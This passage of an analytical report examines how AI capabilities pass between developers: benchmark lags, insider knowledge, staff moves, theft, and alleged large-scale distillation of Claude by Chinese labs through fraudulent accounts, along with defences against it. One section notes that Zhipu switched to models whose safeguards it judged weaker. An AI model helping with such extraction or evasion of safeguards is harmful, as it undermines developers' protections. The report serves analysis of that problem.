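Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. In the MIT regression, shared progress accounts for a factor of 7.5 over about 19 months, or 3.5 a year.

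Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured public knowledge more directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on different combinations. Better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and better data by a factor of 12. The two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year.

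If total progress is a factor of 6 a year, shared progress makes up about 70 percent of it on a log scale by the first estimate (log 3.5 / log 6) and 35 percent by the second (log 1.9 / log 6). The true share could easily lie outside this range. Patel and Han studied only pretraining, with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so they would have missed methods that help only at large scale. The other two estimates use different models and tests. A company that made many of the shared discoveries itself also gets less of its progress from outside than these percentages suggest.

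Some of the remainder is secret. Anthropic blacked out parts of METR's report that described what was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Anthropic evidently believes that its competitors have not yet found these methods and could use them.

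### How far behind the followers are

More evidence comes from how long followers take to match the leaders' results. The most common comparison is between open-weight models and closed ones, which people can use only through services run by the developer or its partners.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about three months behind the best models overall since the start of 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag sometimes disappeared. In mid-2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

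From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months. Epoch AI calculated this by taking the best open-weight model on each day and measuring the time since the last date on which no model was significantly better. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. If it has to score strictly higher, the average lag is six months.

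Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but open-weight models as a group were only three months behind. The two lags can differ because the open-weight group also included Meta's models, and because the Chinese comparison counted two models as equal only if they were within one point of each other.

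Open-weight models lag further behind when the test questions are secret. In 2026 they were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Their developers may have trained on the public questions or adjusted the models to do well on them. But part of the difference may come from the testing. To keep private questions from leaking, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty software at those companies can lower the scores.

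Cybersecurity tests also show longer lags than Epoch AI's general index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks and one from just under seven months earlier on the simulated attacks.

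The table includes two newer figures, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists for September and October 2026.

| Who is behind whom | Test | Period or date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI's general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI's general index | January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Open-weight behind closed | AISI's cyber tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
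| Open-weight behind closed | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese behind American | Epoch AI's general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 |

It is unclear whether followers are catching up. The lag on Epoch AI's general index grew slightly. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber tests of models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 caught up only with models released before April 2026. That month, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. A follower that quickly matches the models released before a jump may take much longer to match those released after it.

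### What insiders know

A developer may know how to build something long before it has built it, so the lag in knowledge can differ from the lag in models. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck estimated how much more people inside an AI company know than well-connected outsiders. Buck guessed that a crystal ball would have to see two and a half months ahead to be as useful as a job at such a company.

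This is a personal estimate, though staff at AI companies gave Buck similar answers. It concerns information that helps make AI safe, whereas an engineer trying to copy a model would value different secrets. Buck talks to these companies' employees all the time and hears their gossip, so most outsiders are probably further behind. Insiders don't know everything either, because companies restrict some information to certain teams, and an employee of one company usually has to wait for news from another.

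Several older secrets lasted much longer than two and a half months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Buck thinks there are fewer secrets of this kind now, because competition makes companies release new models sooner. A company that got far ahead would face less competitive pressure and could keep its best models to itself.

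Buck also doubts that companies have many important secrets about algorithms, partly because open-weight models are so close behind despite less compute and worse data. But as Buck notes, many of these models were trained on closed models' answers, so their developers' own methods may be further behind than the models' scores are.

### Why a short lag does not prove copying

Two developers can stay close in model quality without learning anything from each other. If both start from the same published methods and buy similar numbers of chips, they will probably make similarly good models at about the same time. As in the gap model, a follower that copies nothing can have the same lag as one that copies nearly everything.

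AI developers independently make the same discoveries often enough to matter. In 2022, DeepMind published an influential finding on how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. Someone who looked only at what the three companies did after publication might have concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had learned it from DeepMind.

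A follower's actual lag is more informative when compared with the lag one would expect from its compute. ChinaTalk describes such a calculation by the think tank IFP. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own experiments, that Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months by training on the answers of American models. That leaves them 6.5 months behind, close to the seven months Epoch AI measured.

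The agreement is encouraging, but the 13-month figure is uncertain. A 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months only if compute and algorithms together improve about 13-fold a year. If they improved only sixfold a year, the same advantage would be worth about 19 months, and Chinese developers would have to be making up 12 months somehow. They might be copying more than IFP thinks, or using their compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk doubts the second explanation, since developers with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements.

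The measured lag is uncertain too. Epoch AI dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because American companies tend to hold back their best models for longer than Chinese ones do, as Anthropic did with Mythos. If Chinese developers are nine months behind, and their shortage of compute alone would have put them 13 months behind, they have made up only four months, not 6.5. Scores tuned to public benchmarks would reduce that further. But if the shortage would have put them 19 months behind, they have made up ten.

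## How knowledge passes between AI developers

Chinese developers probably make up for part of their shortage of compute by learning from American ones. An advance can reach a rival through a published article, a new employee who knows about it, a copied file, or millions of answers from the original developer's model. These routes differ in speed and in what knowledge they transfer.

### Articles, people and downloads

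A published article reaches every developer on the same day. It usually explains a method but leaves out the training data and most of the failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of methods published by DeepSeek, which had far less compute than the leading American developers: a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and a design that lets a model run with less memory. Larger rivals could read about both. They may gain more from an article than smaller developers do, because some methods save more compute at larger scale.

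Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge that published articles leave out. Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in April 2026 that a company's secrets about algorithms often come down to a few sentences, and that researchers frequently take them along when they change employers or countries (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Knowledge passes this way only when someone moves, but the transfer can then take as little as an afternoon. California, where many leading American developers are based, does not enforce non-compete agreements, which makes it easier for researchers to join a competitor.

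Researchers move both to and from the leading developers, for example from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, or from universities to large companies. Because of pay, more probably move to the leaders than away from them. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after allowing for lower prices in China, the American salaries are about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there.

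When a company releases an open-weight model, other developers get a finished capability within hours, though not the data or the full recipe behind it. Developers with little compute gain most, since they can adapt a model they could not have trained themselves. But this depends on companies continuing to release such models. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with open ones, while Meta, once the best-known advocate of open models, has been moving toward closed ones. Alibaba releases the weights of most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

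### Rebuilding an advance from an outline

Sometimes a rival learns little more than that something works. In late 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict protein shapes far better than any competitor. Outsiders knew that the program compared the sequences of related proteins, used the same attention technique as language models, and went from sequence to structure in one system. They did not know its detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it.

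Within seven months of AlphaFold 2's win in a protein-structure prediction competition, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team published it on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published its full method. On the competition's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80 out of 100 for structural accuracy, and AlphaFold 2 about 90. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold took about half as much compute to train. An outline of DeepMind's method and the news that it worked were therefore enough for the team to reproduce most of the advance. The case doesn't show how far the team would have got without the news.

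OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a similar effect. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 but hid most of the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Several other developers had reasoning models within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it scored 97.3 percent on a test of competition mathematics, about the same as a version of o1 from the previous month. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, about four points below o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess.

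DeepSeek seems to have done much of this work itself. Before R1, it trained an experimental model by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples to imitate. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), this raised the model's score on a hard mathematics contest from 15.6 to 71 percent. The gain came from trial and error rather than copied answers, although the model's earlier training data may have included text generated by other companies' models.

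Four months is also only the gap between the two releases, which may differ from the time DeepSeek needed to copy o1. OpenAI had worked on o1 in secret for many months, and DeepSeek may have started before o1 was announced. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning working about two weeks after the announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably already found most of the method, and learned from the announcement mainly that it was worth finishing.

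Nobody in Collins's study built a TEA laser from written sources alone, yet these teams succeeded with less than a full article. This may be because software depends less on tacit knowledge than lasers do, or is quicker to test. The teams were also experts in their fields, so they had the absorptive capacity to use a hint.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, originally required access to the probabilities the teacher model assigns to each possible next word. To complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 95 percent, "Sydney" 4 percent and everything else 1 percent. A student that sees all these probabilities learns more than one that sees only the word "Canberra". Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the full probabilities, so a rival has to train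 on the text of the answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this is not distillation in the technical sense, but most people now use the word for both.

Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. With full access to the original model, or teacher, they can save a lot. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports that small distilled models were 2 to 10 times cheaper to pretrain than comparable models. That figure excludes the cost of training the teacher, which took about 18 times as much compute as training its largest student. A developer that distills a rival's model avoids most of the teacher's training cost.

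DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller open-weight models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen. This took only about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows the percentage of questions that R1 and four of the smaller models answered correctly. The sizes count only the parameters a model uses at any one time.

| Model | Parameters in use | AIME (mathematics contest) | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (advanced science) |
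|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but less than half on the other two tests, so a single test can make distillation look much better or worse than it is. DeepSeek also found that small models learned more from R1's answers than from the reinforcement learning that had produced R1's abilities.

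In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI concluded, with little confidence, that distillation might reduce the compute a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold. If distillation cut that need by a factor of four, a tenfold gap would shrink to a 2.5-fold one.

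IFP's estimate of 6.5 months also implies a factor of about four. But both estimates rely partly on DeepSeek's experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Distillation does less for a developer that wants to overtake the model it learns from. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers use a rival's answers mainly early on, to start a model off in a new skill. They typically collect around a million prompts with good answers, and the strongest model is often not the best source of those answers. Then they have to filter the data, produce more of it and run a great deal of reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks distillation contributes a smaller part of the result as developers do more of this later training.

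### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

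The accusations have since grown. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which calls distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge baseless, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry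 argued that companies everywhere distill, including American ones that distill Chinese models. Four of the accused companies did not immediately respond to questions from AP, according to its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses, other technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders have not verified its counts, and Anthropic has a stake in the claims because it competes with these developers and campaigns for export controls on chips. Even so, detailed reports from several American companies make it likely that large-scale distillation took place.

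How much the Chinese companies gained is much less certain. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not say exactly how large they were. The number of exchanges is a poor guide. Epoch AI uses Lambert's guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange, at which MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens by February and DeepSeek only 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total could make a real difference to a model's later training, while DeepSeek's is less than it used to teach its own small models.

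Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers, but that several other factors are at least as important, including their own inventions and other ways of obtaining American secrets. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also doubts that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress.

The agencies based their opposite conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of effort than of results. They also list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but all three came out after the original R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected K3, and the only case involving Fable that Anthropic describes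 in its September report concerns Zhipu. The agencies may have secret evidence, but Toner's account is more convincing given what they have published.

Test scores can't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from distilling American models and how much from their own engineering. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which gives these figures, accepts this limitation even though it is highly critical of the Chinese companies.

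### Theft

A follower can gain some of a model's abilities through distillation, but stealing the model's parameters gives it all of them at once, without a research team or months of training. A leading model's parameter file is probably several terabytes, which makes it hard to steal unnoticed. Notes on algorithms are far smaller and may be more useful than the parameters for building the next model.

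Toner lists three thefts from leading AI companies or their suppliers. In 2023 someone broke into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American developers. None of these thieves is known to have taken the parameters of a leading model. Chip designs are of limited use without access to an advanced factory, and one Taiwanese company owns nearly all of those factories.

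### Why an idea is not enough

A follower that learns a leader's method still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months and the leader's capability triples every year, the leader will be about 1.3 times as capable when the follower finishes as it was when the follower started. This assumes that the follower gets everything right the first time and has as many chips as the leader.

Followers also have to run experiments to find out which parts of an idea matter. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that they still have to do expensive research despite copying. They might also be using the experiments to find new methods, but both purposes require chips.

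Even distillation takes compute. Lambert argues that Chinese developers could not afford to use a model as expensive as Fable as a teacher throughout reinforcement learning. A company with more chips can also run more copies of its best model to do research, which may widen its lead.

### What leaders learn from others

Leading developers also copy from others. They read what academics and smaller companies publish, and they can examine any open-weight model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. American companies also learn from each other without permission. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale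 campaigns*, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

Customers may be another source of knowledge. Programmers, lawyers and scientists show AI companies their work in detail every day. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers not to train on what they submit, unless the customer agrees. But *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) argues that the contracts are vague. They may not cover summaries that a company derives from customers' requests, for example, or the use of those requests to design tests. Dinneen and Vagle don't know whether any company exploits these gaps, and customers would hardly be able to tell.

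### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

This uncertainty mattered in a dispute over one of the most famous problems in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

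The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem together but had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Live Science and KDnuggets, in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026), report both sides.

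A computer has confirmed that the proof is correct, but this does not show where the idea came from. Both groups could have started from the same published mathematics, so similar methods would not prove copying. Copying would also remain possible if the wording differed, because someone who hears that a certain method looks promising can pass that on in one sentence, and thousands of agents can then work out the details without seeing the original.

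In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise even without an outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). This shows that they had a powerful approach, but because their proof came after OpenAI's, it can't show what OpenAI had heard in the summer. Dated drafts could establish what Buckmaster and Alpöge knew first, and OpenAI's records could show what its staff told the agents to try. Neither would show whether OpenAI would have found its proof without a hint. If OpenAI's system found the proof again without one, that would show it didn't need a hint, but it could still have had one the first time.

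### Attempts to slow the flow

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide their models' full reasoning or show only a summary, partly because reasoning is such useful training data. Summaries give limited protection, however. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that student models still improved when trained on summaries from commercial models.

Allouah and colleagues also tested defences that alter a teacher's answers to make them less useful for training. Earlier researchers had assumed that a student would learn equally from every answer. When Allouah and colleagues let students give more weight to the most useful answers, the students' accuracy on mathematics problems rose by roughly half, for example from 40 to 60 percent. The best earlier defence made the teacher take 2.9 times as long to answer. Their own defence reduced this to 1.6 times, but they concluded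 that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and sometimes asks users to prove their identity. Its own reports suggest that bans mostly move the problem elsewhere. When Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes how Anthropic told senators in June about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba over about six weeks. The total for May to July was more than five times as high. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the figures give no sign that the campaigns were shrinking. Some developers also buy records of other people's conversations with Claude, which is even harder to prevent.

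Withholding a model seems to work better. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Strong safeguards also helped when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's skill in cybersecurity. Zhipu gave up and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. A company's defences can therefore protect its own secrets without stopping a follower from learning much the same thing from a competitor.

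American developers share some information about distillation, but Toner reports that their lawyers urge caution because cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. Toner asked the Justice Department to clarify what cooperation the law allows, and Congress to make it easier for companies to vet and monitor staff who handle secrets. Toner also warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good by driving away legitimate customers or diverting resources from work on other threats.

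*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that Congress is considering penalties for Chinese companies that unfairly copy American models, and that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses distillation as a pretext to suppress its companies. The analyst Ben Thompson would instead bar American companies from using their terms of service to forbid distillation, at least by other American companies. He argues that distillation is nearly impossible to stop and that what the leading companies learned should help others innovate (quoted in Willison, 2026).

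Nobody has yet cut off distillation completely, so how that would affect the followers can only be forecast. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback. Independent developers would suffer most, while large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Chinese suppliers would start producing whatever training data the independent developers could no longer get from American models.
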